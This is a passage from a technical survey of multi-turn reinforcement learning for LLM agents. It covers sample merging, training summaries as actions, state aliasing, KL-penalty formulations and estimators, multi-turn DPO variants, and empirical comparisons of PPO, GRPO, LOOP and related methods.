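*Merging* joins two model calls into one training sample when the second prompt begins with exactly the tokens of the first prompt and its output. Otherwise, the software starts a new sample. In Agent Lightning's coding runs, which used merging, 36% of attempts stayed in a single sample and the average attempt produced 2.4 samples, so most of the repetition disappeared.

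*Tree packing* stores a shared beginning once and prevents the branches from attending to one another. It gives the same result as separate calls and can save more computation, but it requires complicated changes to the training software.

*Substitution* puts the model's original tokens back into the next prompt wherever the text matches. He et al. warn that the training prompt may then differ from the one the model read, and they name AReaL and verl as training frameworks that use this approach. The criticism holds only if the framework substitutes the tokens after the model has written its next output. But He et al. describe these frameworks as substituting the tokens when a request arrives, which suggests that the model does read the substituted tokens. *ProRL Agent* (2026) also puts the original tokens into the next input, so the model trains on the same tokens it saw during generation.

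### One reward for several samples

Every sample from an attempt receives the attempt's reward, so early calls still get credit for later results. The baseline should count each attempt once, not once per sample, for the same reason that it should not count a trajectory once per turn. A quirk of tokenization alone can change the number of samples in an attempt.

He and colleagues compared three versions on a coding agent. The scores are the success rates on validation tasks, in percent:

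| Baseline | Averaging of the loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average over samples | Over all tokens in the batch | 35.0 |
| Average over attempts | Over all tokens in the batch | 33.1 |
| Average over attempts | Within each attempt, then over attempts | 38.2 |

Correcting the baseline alone lowered the score slightly. The highest-scoring version divides by the attempt's length, despite the bias this causes. He et al. chose it because long failures made the token mean unstable late in training. The scores are weak evidence for or against these choices. If they come from the 400 tasks set aside for testing, each has a standard error of about 2.4 points.

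The full system raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs, from 41.8% to 56.4% with about 6,000 training tasks. This shows that the approach works in a real harness, but not how much of the gain came from training on the exact contexts the model saw.

### Summaries as actions

When a separate, frozen model writes the summaries, they are part of the environment, and training should mask them. *ReSum* (2025), a method for search agents, was designed for such a summarizer. $K$ summaries split an attempt into $K+1$ segments, which all share the reward for the final answer.

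When the agent writes its own summaries, they are outputs of the policy like any other. In *Beyond the Context Window*, Lu, Sun and colleagues (2026) derive SUPO, a policy-gradient method that trains tool use and summaries together. A summary $m$ written in context $c$ contributes $R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid c)$ to the gradient.

Leaving this term out can be expensive. Suppose that after a lookup, the agent must summarize the page before it answers, and its summary keeps the fact only half the time. Success is 90% if the fact survives and 30% if it doesn't, no better than a guess. With lookup probability $p$ and probability $k$ of keeping the fact,

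$$J = 0.3 + 0.6\,p\,k.$$

When both are 0.5, raising either one helps equally. If the training code masks the summary as though a tool had written it, $k$ may stay at 0.5, which caps success at 60% even if the agent always looks the fact up. Training the summary as well can raise success to 90%.

Lu and colleagues report that SUPO significantly improved success on function calling and search, with a working context no longer than the baselines'. On complex searches, the agent improved further when they allowed it more rounds of summarization than in training. In a reproduction for *ContextPilot* (2026), SUPO triggered a summary at 28,500 tokens, 95% of the maximum input. Like SUPO, *CompactionRL* (2026) gives the final reward to both kinds of segment, but it normally keeps the last two steps verbatim alongside the summary.

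A single final reward is a noisy measure of a summary's quality because many later turns also affect the outcome. A different method called *ReSum* (2026), designed for long reasoning rather than search, branches at points where the model summarizes, then compares the continuations. The paper reports a 4% accuracy gain and 18.6% shorter responses.

Other methods change the reward. *RECAP* (2026) rewards a summary for distorting the agent's later behaviour as little as possible, and estimates the distortion from one sampled continuation. This is a more direct training signal for the summary than the final outcome. But it may penalize a summary that helps the agent by leaving out a distraction.

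*SUMONE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead hides random parts of the history and rewards the summary if a frozen model can use it to reconstruct them, with a penalty for length. The summarizer needs no task rewards, and Zhang and colleagues could attach it to other agents without further training. However, the reconstruction reward doesn't favor the one sentence that contains the answer over the rest of the page.

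### What exact records cannot repair

Recording the context makes the gradient right for an agent that reads that context. It does not bring back what the context leaves out. *State aliasing* occurs when two different histories shrink to the same context, so the agent must respond to both in the same way. If $V^*$ is the best expected reward with the full history and $V^*_\phi$ is the best with the shortened one, then

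$$V^*_\phi \le V^*.$$

For example, suppose a customer tells a booking agent whether they want a window or an aisle seat, and each is equally likely. By the time the agent books, the harness has dropped that message from the context. If the agent cannot recover the information, it will choose the right seat at most half the time, however long it trains. It could choose correctly every time if the message were still in its context.

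Omitting an earlier action from the context sometimes does no harm. In the original two-turn example, a careful answer is better whether the agent looked something up or guessed, so the agent doesn't need to know which it did.

Aliasing can also make randomness useful. Suppose a file is in one of two folders, and the agent's context doesn't show which one it has already searched. An agent that always searches the same folder finds the file half the time, while one that picks at random finds it within five tries 97% of the time. An agent with the full history needs at most two tries. A policy gradient can learn the random strategy, unlike a method that settles on one best action per context.

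Training can sometimes teach the agent to avoid the problem. The booking agent could repeat the seat preference in its own messages, save it to a file or ask the customer again. These actions all come before the booking, so the agent learns them only if early turns get credit for the final result. A critic that reads the full history can also help, just as the critic in SWEET-RL reads more than the agent does.

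Several papers study how much a summary can safely omit. *Learning to Decide with Just Enough* (2025) uses the term *context sufficiency* to mean that a summary omits nothing that matters. *MaxIM* (2026) treats the summary as the memory of an agent that sees only part of its situation, and bounds the reward lost.

Li, Cao and colleagues attribute the lower optimum to flattened training, but RTPO has the same limit whenever its recorded context is shortened. The loss in performance may be large. In their own results, SeeUPO scored 20.0% on AIME 2024 in the main experiment and 73.3% in the test with full histories. The two experiments also used different models, so the context may not explain the whole gap.

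Lu and colleagues list degraded instruction following among the problems of long-context training, so a real model may do better with a good summary than with the full history, even though the best possible policy would not. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) replaced the history with the output of a learned Python program and found no systematic loss of success on ALFWorld, while greatly shortening the input for most tasks. However, small losses would be hard to detect in some of its comparisons. In one, the full-history agent's success rate ranged from 42% to 92% between runs.

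## Keeping the agent close to a reference model

For a single response, the best policy under a KL penalty has a simple formula, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) relies on it. The formula fails for trajectories when the environment's replies are random. Policy-gradient methods don't need the formula, but GRPO's usual way of applying the penalty has other errors.

### The best policy for a single response

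The goal is to maximize the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big[ R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \Big].$$

Consider the policy that multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{R/\beta}$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

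The normalizing constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $R = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. If we substitute this for $R$ in the objective, the reference model cancels:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big].$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. The divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

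### The agent cannot change the environment's odds

Applying the same formula to whole trajectories, which multiplies each one's probability by $e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$, may give a distribution that the agent cannot produce, because the agent controls only its own outputs.

Suppose a safe action pays 0.6, while a gamble pays 1 or 0 with equal chance. The reference model picks each action half the time, and $\beta = 1$:

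| Trajectory | Probability under the reference | Multiplier | Probability after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, pays 0.6 | 0.50 | 1.82 | 0.495 |
| Gamble, pays 1 | 0.25 | 2.72 | 0.369 |
| Gamble, pays 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.136 |

After reweighting, gambles win 73% of the time, but the agent cannot control how often they win. If it simply copies the reweighted share of safe actions, it plays safe 49.5% of the time and slightly favours the gamble, although the gamble pays only 0.5 on average. The correct calculation uses that average, weighting the safe action by $e^{0.6}$ and the gamble by $e^{0.5}$, so the agent should play safe 52.5% of the time.

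The gap is small because $\beta$ is large compared with the rewards. With $\beta = 0.1$, reweighting trajectories gives the safe action a share of 3.5% instead of the correct 73%.

The earlier two-turn example shows the same problem with a reward of 0 or 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that makes each choice half the time, reweighting trajectories puts 75% of the weight on those with a lookup. Lookups make up almost exactly the same share of the reference model's successful attempts, so the formula does little more than reproduce those attempts. An agent that followed it would succeed 75% of the time. The best policy under the penalty looks the fact up 99.8% of the time and answers carefully 73% of the time, which raises its success rate to 92%.

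### The turn-by-turn solution

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, state the correct solution, which comes from older work on reinforcement learning. It works backwards from the last turn $T$ using *soft values*, which already account for the cost of later penalties:

$$Q_\beta(h_t,a_t) = \begin{cases} R & t = T \\ \mathbb{E}_{o_t}\big[V_\beta(h_{t+1})\big] & t < T \end{cases} \qquad V_\beta(h_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{Q_\beta(h_t,a)/\beta}\big]$$

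$$\pi^*(a_t \mid h_t) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)\, e^{(Q_\beta(h_t,a_t) - V_\beta(h_t))/\beta}.$$

If the final reward is itself random, $R$ stands for its average given the history and the last action. The agent can shift its choices toward better actions but incurs a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so $V_\beta$ lies between the average and the maximum of $Q_\beta$. The formulas take a plain average over the environment's replies because the agent can't shift them. With $\beta = 0.1$ in the two-turn example, the soft value is 0.91 after a lookup and 0.31 after a guess.

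A policy-gradient method can reach this solution without computing soft values. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL divergence between two policies' trajectories equals the expected sum of their divergences at each turn, because the environment's probabilities cancel. Subtracting the penalty from the reward therefore gives the right objective even when the replies are random.

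### What this does to DPO

DPO uses the single-response formula in reverse. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers response $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(R_w - R_l)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Replacing each reward with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$ gives

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\Big( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \Big).$$

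Both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Training can then fit the policy directly to the raters' choices, without a separate reward model.

Over several turns, each history has its own normalizing constant. Xiong and colleagues add up the turn-by-turn equations and find

$$R(\tau) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)} + V_\beta(x) + \underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \Big( V_\beta(h_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}_{o_t}\big[V_\beta(h_{t+1})\big] \Big)}_{\text{luck}}.$$

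The value of the prompt, $V_\beta(x)$, cancels between two trajectories for the same task. The last sum, which measures how lucky the agent was with the environment's replies, usually does not cancel. It is $+0.5$ for a winning gamble and $-0.5$ for a losing one. If the history determines every reply, this sum is zero and DPO is correct for whole trajectories.

The harm depends on how raters choose. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the rewards in the gamble example, they prefer the safe action 52.3% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, DPO then chooses the safe action 52.3% of the time, very close to the correct 52.5%. If raters always prefer the higher reward, each action wins half of the comparisons and DPO stays at 50%. If the gamble won 55% of the time, these raters would lead DPO to favour it, even though its average payoff of 0.55 is below the safe action's 0.6, because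 their comparisons record how often each action wins but not by how much.

The luck term also affects Yao and colleagues' derivation of REINFORCE, which assumes that reward minus the weighted log-ratio is the same for every response under the best policy. If the replies are random, no policy makes this value the same for every trajectory. Their final update is unaffected because it is the ordinary policy gradient.

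### Repairs from 2024

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derive DPO in *From r to Q\** with each token as a separate action. The next state is always the current text plus the new token, so transitions are deterministic and DPO remains correct at the token level. They suggest that training on full trajectories could also teach agents to explore well, but the derivation supports this only when the environment is deterministic.

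Xiong and colleagues apply the trajectory version, M-DPO, to models that solve maths problems with a Python interpreter, and mask the interpreter's text. They can ignore the luck term because running the same code normally gives the same output. They warn that the loss without this term is biased for conversations with people. They suggest estimating the term with a learned value model and including it in the loss, but leave this to future work.

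Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, change the penalty instead. Their method, DMPO, penalizes changes in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. The formula for the best frequencies has one normalizing constant for all states, which cancels after scaling by trajectory length. However, the states the agent visits depend partly on the environment, and in the gamble example the formula again requires more winning gambles than the environment will provide. Shi and colleagues admit that the agent may be unable to reach this optimum, and call their loss a good approximation.

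DMPO also gives early turns more weight. With a discount factor close to 1, the last of twenty turns counts a twentieth as much as the first. This weighting may explain more of DMPO's benefit than the new penalty does. When the losing attempts contained repeated actions or meaningless text, DPO's performance fell quickly as those attempts got longer, while DMPO's did not.

Shani and colleagues' method, MTPO, handles random replies properly. A preference model compares two finished conversations, and a critic estimates how each reply affects the final preference and the later KL penalties. The agent trains against itself and provably converges to a policy that no other policy beats on average, once the penalty is included. The proof assumes a separate table entry for every state, and the version for language models drops one of the theory's two KL terms.

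REFUEL, the method in *Regressing the Relative Future*, avoids the problem by comparing two continuations of the same history:

1. Run the current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ to a randomly chosen turn.
2. Sample two replies, $a$ and $a'$, and continue each conversation to the end, which gives rewards $R$ and $R'$.
3. Fit the new policy by minimizing

$$\Big( \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid h)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a' \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a' \mid h)} - (R - R') \Big)^2.$$

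Both replies follow the same history, so they share a normalizing constant, which cancels. The difference in rewards still depends partly on luck, but a least-squares fit learns the average difference. In the gamble example, that average is 0.1, and with $\beta = 1$ REFUEL gets the correct 52.5%. The drawback is that REFUEL, like other branching methods, has to return to an earlier turn.

| Method | Exact with random replies? | Extra requirement | Result in 2024 |
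|---|---|---|---|
| M-DPO | No | None | In repeated rounds, raised a 9B model from 51.0% to 54.5% on MATH |
| DMPO | No | None | Beat DPO in 8 of 10 comparisons, by at most 0.025 in average reward |
| MTPO | Yes | Critic and preference model | A judge preferred its best variant to single-turn training in 72% of comparisons (770M model) |
| REFUEL | Yes | Returning to earlier turns | 56.6% average win rate against the original 8B model, compared with 54.2% for the same loss on stored histories |

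These models are far behind current agents, so the results are useful mainly for comparing methods. Even for that purpose, none of the experiments isolates the luck term. The M-DPO test involved no luck to correct for, and the judge in the MTPO test was the same model that supplied the training preferences. REFUEL's advantage over the same loss on stored histories comes from training on conversations that the current model produced, and it was larger in later turns. At turn 5, REFUEL's win rate was 58.6%, compared with 55.4% for a 70-billion-parameter model, although each figure comes from 500 conversations and has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

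REFUEL measures drift from the previous round's policy, so the agent can gradually move far from the original model. Xiong and colleagues compared a fixed reference with one updated each round and found that updating gave better results on problems like those in training. They expect a fixed reference to preserve more of the model's other abilities.

### Three ways to estimate the penalty

Training code can't compute the KL divergence over all possible trajectories, so it estimates the divergence from sampled tokens. Write $\ell = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for a sampled token. The common estimators are

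$$k_1 = \ell, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\ell^2, \qquad k_3 = e^{-\ell} + \ell - 1.$$

GRPO uses $k_3$. Both $k_1$ and $k_3$ equal the KL divergence on average, but $k_3$ is usually less noisy. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that an estimate with the correct average need not have a gradient with the correct average. The policy affects the divergence both through the value of $\ell$ and through which tokens it samples. Differentiating the estimate, as GRPO does, captures only the first effect.

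The code can subtract the estimate from the reward, as PPO does, or add it to the loss and differentiate it, as GRPO does. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both places on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using single answers to maths problems. The table adds the pull that each version exerts in a simple case, where the reference answers carefully half the time and the agent does so 99% of the time. Positive numbers pull the agent back toward the reference:

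| Estimator and place | Average pull | Training in Shah and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | 0.045 (correct) | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | Unstable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | −0.44 | Collapsed |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 0.49 | Stable |
| $k_2$ in the loss | 0.045 (correct) | Not tested |

With $k_3$ in the reward, the penalty pushes the agent away from the reference. Suppose the agent now answers hastily less often than the reference does. When it does answer hastily, $k_1$ gives a bonus of 3.9. But $k_3$ is never negative, and here it gives a penalty of 45, which makes hasty answers even rarer. This could explain the collapse.

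With $k_1$ in the loss, the penalty adds only noise. Shah and colleagues saw instability with the 7-billion-parameter model at two of the penalty strengths they tried, and with the 8-billion-parameter model at all but one. The correct version, $k_1$ in the reward, gave better results on maths and unrelated science questions. Using $k_3$ in both places would also be correct with fresh data, because the two errors cancel ($0.49 - 0.44 = 0.05$).

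GRPO's version, which puts $k_3$ in the loss, does pull the agent toward the reference, but its gradient is that of the reversed divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta]$. The two divergences are nearly equal while the policies are close, but they differ a lot once the agent becomes nearly certain of something the reference was unsure about. With $\beta = 0.1$, the agent in the two-turn example looks the fact up 99.8% of the time under the correct penalty and 92% of the time under the reversed one.

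Tang and Munos found little practical difference between putting $k_3$ in the loss and using the correct token-level gradient when an 8-billion-parameter model stayed close to its reference during maths training. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the divergence between them. There, the model made little progress with $k_3$ in the loss, while the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence.

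*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) confirm that differentiating $k_2$ gives the right gradient for a single token, although the value of $k_2$ is wrong. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* also describes a hybrid that reports $k_3$'s value but uses $k_2$'s gradient. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) applied the estimators to whole responses and found that $k_3$ caused sudden jumps in the gradient, while $k_2$ stayed stable. This doesn't contradict Shah and colleagues, who applied $k_3$ token by token. Over a whole response, the term $e^{-\ell}$ in $k_3$ is the product of all the token ratios, and a hundred ratios of 1.05 multiply to 131.

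### The effect of early turns on later divergence

Even the right gradient for each token is incomplete. Let $k$ and $j$ run over all the tokens the model writes in a trajectory, and let $c_k$ be the text before token $k$. The full gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[ \sum_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid c_k) \sum_{j \ge k} \ell_j \Big].$$

Each token affects its own divergence from the reference model and all later divergence. A penalty in the loss keeps only the $j = k$ terms, so it ignores the effect on later divergence, just as scoring each turn by its immediate reward ignores the effect on later rewards.

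Suppose the agent looks facts up half the time, as the reference does. After a lookup, it answers carefully 90% of the time, compared with the reference's 50%. After a guess, it behaves like the reference. The divergence is then 0.37 after a lookup and zero after a guess. The full gradient discourages lookups with a strength of $0.25 \times 0.37 = 0.09$, while a penalty in the loss has no effect on the first turn.

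In Tang and Munos's imitation experiment, including the later terms reduced the divergence faster than the best token-level version. Subtracting a baseline, or leaving out each token's irrelevant earlier terms, helped further. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces noise in another way, by deriving an unbiased gradient from the exact divergence at each position, averaged over all possible next tokens instead of only the sampled one. Differentiating only those exact values would still miss the later terms.

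All of these experiments used single responses. The omission should matter more for agents, because an early turn can change everything the agent reads and writes afterwards. For the same reason, the full penalty can become very strong. In one of REFUEL's tests, the trained models' divergence from the reference was 61 to 122 per conversation of at most five turns. With *DeepSeekMath*'s $\beta$ of 0.04, the full penalty would be 2.5 to 4.9, more than the usual reward of 1 for success. The penalty would also give the agent a reason to stop early, since every further turn adds divergence.

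A developer who wants to optimize the stated objective should put $k_1$ in the reward and choose a smaller $\beta$ for longer tasks. Someone who only wants each message to stay fluent may reasonably prefer a token-level penalty with $k_2$, which doesn't discourage the agent from reaching situations where it has learned to act differently from the reference model. Shah and colleagues note that none of the versions they tested has the correct gradient when the data comes from an older policy, but they found that a KL penalty can still stabilize asynchronous training.

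## What training runs do in practice and what the comparisons show

A real training run requires a decision on all six premises at once. Four papers and one commercial service document most of their choices. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, trained an agent on AppWorld with a method called LOOP. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, ran their experiments on small games and a simulated shop. The other two papers compare existing algorithms. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, compare them mostly on text adventures. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, use four kinds of task. The commercial service, from Amazon SageMaker, trains a model in the customer's own environment.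 It launched in June, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI launches multi-turn reinforcement learning for AI agent model customization* (2026).

### Choices on each premise

| Set-up | Early turns get credit for later rewards | Baseline | Divides by length | Old data | Context | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOOP | Yes | Average of the other five attempts | Yes | Several clipped updates per batch | Full history | None |
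| RAGEN | Yes | Average of 16 attempts, or a critic | Yes | One to ten updates per batch | Full history | Yes, but removed in the stabilized version |
| Wang and Ammanabrolu | Yes | Critic or group average | No (PPO) | Clipped, number of updates not stated | Full history | Coefficient 0.001 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes | Average of 16 attempts, matched states or a critic | Not stated | One pass per batch (PPO) | History plus a turn counter | Coefficient 0.001 |
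| SageMaker | Yes | Average of eight attempts by default | Not stated | Up to three training steps old, clipped | Not stated | No setting listed |

None of the five makes the fresh-prompt error. Three of the papers also say they mask the environment's text. The exception is *RAGEN*, in which Wang and colleagues give a formula that sums over every token in the trajectory. They mention a "selective response mask" only among further variants that might stabilize training. If their code followed the formula, the basic runs also trained the model on the environment's replies.

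The turn counter in Zhu and colleagues' set-up could cause a context mismatch. The counter is in the system prompt, at the top of the context, and changes before every action. One long training sequence can hold only one version of that prompt, so to avoid this the trainer would need a separate record of each call. Zhu and colleagues don't say whether their trainer keeps these records.

SageMaker can train Amazon's Nova Lite 2.0 and three open-weight models with 20 to 31 billion parameters, according to AWS's *Multi-turn reinforcement learning*. AWS's *Hyperparameters reference* lists nine ways to compute advantages, including one that compares each turn separately, but has no entry for masking. The reference advises developers to switch off stale data when diagnosing a collapsed run.

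By default, the service treats an attempt as failed if it takes more than ten minutes, and retries failed attempts up to three times. If the retry replaces the slow attempt, the agent isn't penalized for getting stuck, which also happens when a filter drops void turns.

Model developers' benchmark scores can't show which of these choices matter. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), for instance, reports 74.2% on Deep-SWE v1.1, a software engineering benchmark, up from 54.4% for the previous Flash model. A better update rule could explain that gain, but so could better data or more training.

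### Exact gradients against more updates

LOOP is PPO without a critic. It samples six attempts at a task, subtracts the average reward of the other five from each attempt's reward, and makes several clipped updates on the batch. Chen and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-32B on 72 AppWorld tasks, with up to 40 turns each. The reward was the share of a task's checks that passed.

The agent completed 71.3% of the ordinary test tasks, up from 39.2% before training. OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model, completed 61.9%. That was a striking result for early 2025, but o1 had not trained on AppWorld, so the nine-point lead mostly shows that training on the task helps. The variants are more informative about the algorithm. The scores are percentages of tasks completed:

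| Method | Updates per batch | Importance ratio | Divides by standard deviation | Ordinary tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a critic | Several | Per token | – | 50.8 | 26.4 |
| RLOO | One | – | No | 57.2 | 36.7 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | One | – | Yes | 59.0 | 42.7 |
| LOOP | Several | Whole trajectory | No | 53.3 | 27.7 |
| LOOP | Several | Per turn | No | 64.1 | 40.8 |
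| LOOP | Several | Per token | No | 71.3 | 45.7 |
| LOOP | Several | Per token | Yes | 61.9 | 39.8 |

The whole-trajectory ratio, the product of all the token ratios, corrects exactly for the policy's change, but it did worst of the LOOP variants. Chen and colleagues report that training with it was unstable and that the ratios often hit the clipping limit, which stops the gradient for the whole trajectory.

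RLOO makes one update on fresh data, so its gradient needs no correction, but it still finished 14 points behind the best version of LOOP on the ordinary tasks. In the two rows that divide by the standard deviation, moving from one update to several raised the ordinary score by 2.9 points and lowered the hard score by 2.9. These rows don't support the obvious explanation for the gap, which is that LOOP learns more from each batch.

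The effect of the division itself is just as inconsistent. Chen and colleagues conclude that it generally hurts, and it lowered LOOP's score on the ordinary tasks by nine points. Yet GRPO beat RLOO, which doesn't use the division. The two methods also handle length differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the division's effect either.

In *RAGEN*, agents that collected new trajectories for every update learned faster than agents that used each batch five or ten times. However, using each batch ten times requires only a tenth as many trajectories for the same number of updates. Reuse can therefore produce more learning per trajectory even when it produces less per update, which matters because collecting trajectories takes the most resources.

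### Does a critic help?

LOOP's results make critics look like a bad idea. Wang and Ammanabrolu found the opposite in TextWorld, a generator of text adventures. They used two sizes of game. The shorter has two rooms and a four-step solution, and the longer has four rooms and an eight-step solution. Reinforce++ is a version of REINFORCE that normalizes advantages over the whole batch. The figures are success rates on 100 unseen games, in percent:

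| Game and model | Untrained | PPO | RLOO | Reinforce++ | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter, 1.5B | 15 | 88 | 51 | 18 | 18 |
| Longer, 1.5B | 1 | 59 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Shorter, 7B | 65 | 98 | 97 | 72 | 79 |
| Longer, 7B | 28 | 72 | 47 | 33 | 36 |

PPO, the only method here with a critic, came first in every row of the paper's table. The paper concludes that "biased" methods, meaning PPO and GRPO, significantly outperform RLOO, but the table supports this only for PPO, since RLOO beat GRPO in three of the four rows.

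That second gap is hard to explain mathematically. RLOO and GRPO both compare each attempt with its group, and when rewards are 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation changes only how much each task counts. The difference between 51% and 18% suggests that some other setting also differed.

Zhu and colleagues matched the methods more carefully, giving each 16 attempts per task. PPO beat GRPO in FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid without falling into holes, and on BFCL's function calls. GRPO beat PPO on programming and database queries. Both patterns held for models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

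*RAGEN* reports the opposite result for FrozenLake, where GRPO was more stable than PPO. Wang and colleagues suspect that the game's randomness makes states hard to value. Zhu and colleagues used a version without randomness, so both results could be right. Critics may work well where a state's value is easy to predict, which would also fit the results on the simple text adventures.

### Why agents collapse

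Wang and colleagues trained models with 0.5 billion parameters on three simple games, and a 3-billion-parameter model on WebShop, with at most five turns per attempt. In several runs the agent improved and then got much worse. Its reasoning was varied at first but shrank to the same few phrases whatever the situation, a pattern Wang and colleagues call the *Echo Trap*.

With PPO on FrozenLake, the spread of rewards within each group fell sharply at step 40, an early warning sign, since the average reward didn't collapse until step 90. In Sokoban there was no such warning, because the spread and the average fell together near step 10. Gradient spikes usually came last, and runs rarely recovered from them.

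The paper presents the Echo Trap as a problem of multi-turn training, and concludes that methods for single responses may not transfer directly. Its experiments document a real failure, but they don't tie it to the number of turns. Training collapsed on Bandit, a game with only one turn, in which the agent reads the names of two options, picks one and receives a random reward. WebShop has several turns, and neither algorithm collapsed on it. Training a tiny model on one narrow game may be enough to cause the failure.

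The stabilized version, StarPO-S, trains only on the quarter of prompts whose attempts vary most in reward. It also removes the KL penalty and raises the upper clipping limit. In a separate test of the filter with PPO on FrozenLake, keeping 75% of the data delayed collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. Because the filter drops whole prompts, it avoids the bias of dropping individual attempts.

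*CIGPO* (2026) describes another collapse, in a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO to answer HotpotQA questions, with a reward only at the end of each attempt. The model improved, then began to break the required format in every attempt. Every attempt in a group then got the same score, so the model stopped learning. The identical scores explain why the model never recovered, but not why it began to break the format.

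The paper blames credit assignment, arguing that intermediate turns get no learning signal when only the final turn earns a reward. But ordinary GRPO gives every turn the final score. Li, Zhou and colleagues also blamed GRPO's credit assignment for its collapses in the *Turn-PPO* experiments.

### What the training improves

Zhu and colleagues asked where the extra successes come from. They trained Qwen3 models on FrozenLake with a limit of 70 turns, BFCL with 24, and programming (DeepCoder-MT) and database queries (InterCode-SQL) with 10 each. Then they tested the agents with the full limit and with shorter ones, and told the agents how many turns they had. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a quarter of the turns and with all of them. Each figure is the percentage of tasks that the agent solved at least once in eight attempts:

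| Training | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT | BFCL | InterCode-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 / 58.5 | 42.8 / 56.8 | 4.8 / 37.8 | 29.8 / 40.8 |
| GRPO | 31.9 / 78.0 | 31.5 / 66.5 | 3.8 / 45.0 | 27.0 / 49.4 |
| GiGPO | 34.6 / 71.5 | 28.7 / 58.7 | 5.6 / 43.5 | 22.8 / 45.6 |
| PPO | 40.4 / 85.0 | 34.5 / 64.8 | 7.0 / 48.0 | 26.5 / 45.0 |
| GRPO with varied limits | 40.8 / 79.6 | 45.5 / 66.8 | 10.5 / 47.2 | 33.1 / 50.4 |

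Every trained agent beats the untrained one with the full number of turns, but with a quarter of them, the GRPO-trained agent does worse than the untrained one on all four tasks. Some tasks become impossible with so few turns, but that can't explain the programming result, because the agent could in principle submit a correct program on its first turn.

To find out why, they put the trained and untrained 4-billion-parameter models in the same situations and compared their next actions. The GRPO model chose the better action in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of FrozenLake ones. After a deliberately inserted mistake, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. On BFCL, it fixed a failed function call at the next attempt 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the untrained model. Similarly, LOOP's agent gave up after a failed call about a third as often as before.

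Zhu and colleagues treat the weaker single actions as a risk of multi-turn training. They are at least partly what the objective asks for. Suppose an agent may submit a program twice. A careful first submission passes 60% of the time, and if it fails, the second passes half the time. A quick draft passes only 40% of the time, but its test results are more revealing, so the second submission passes 80% of the time:

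$$\text{careful: } 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.80, \qquad \text{quick: } 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.88.$$

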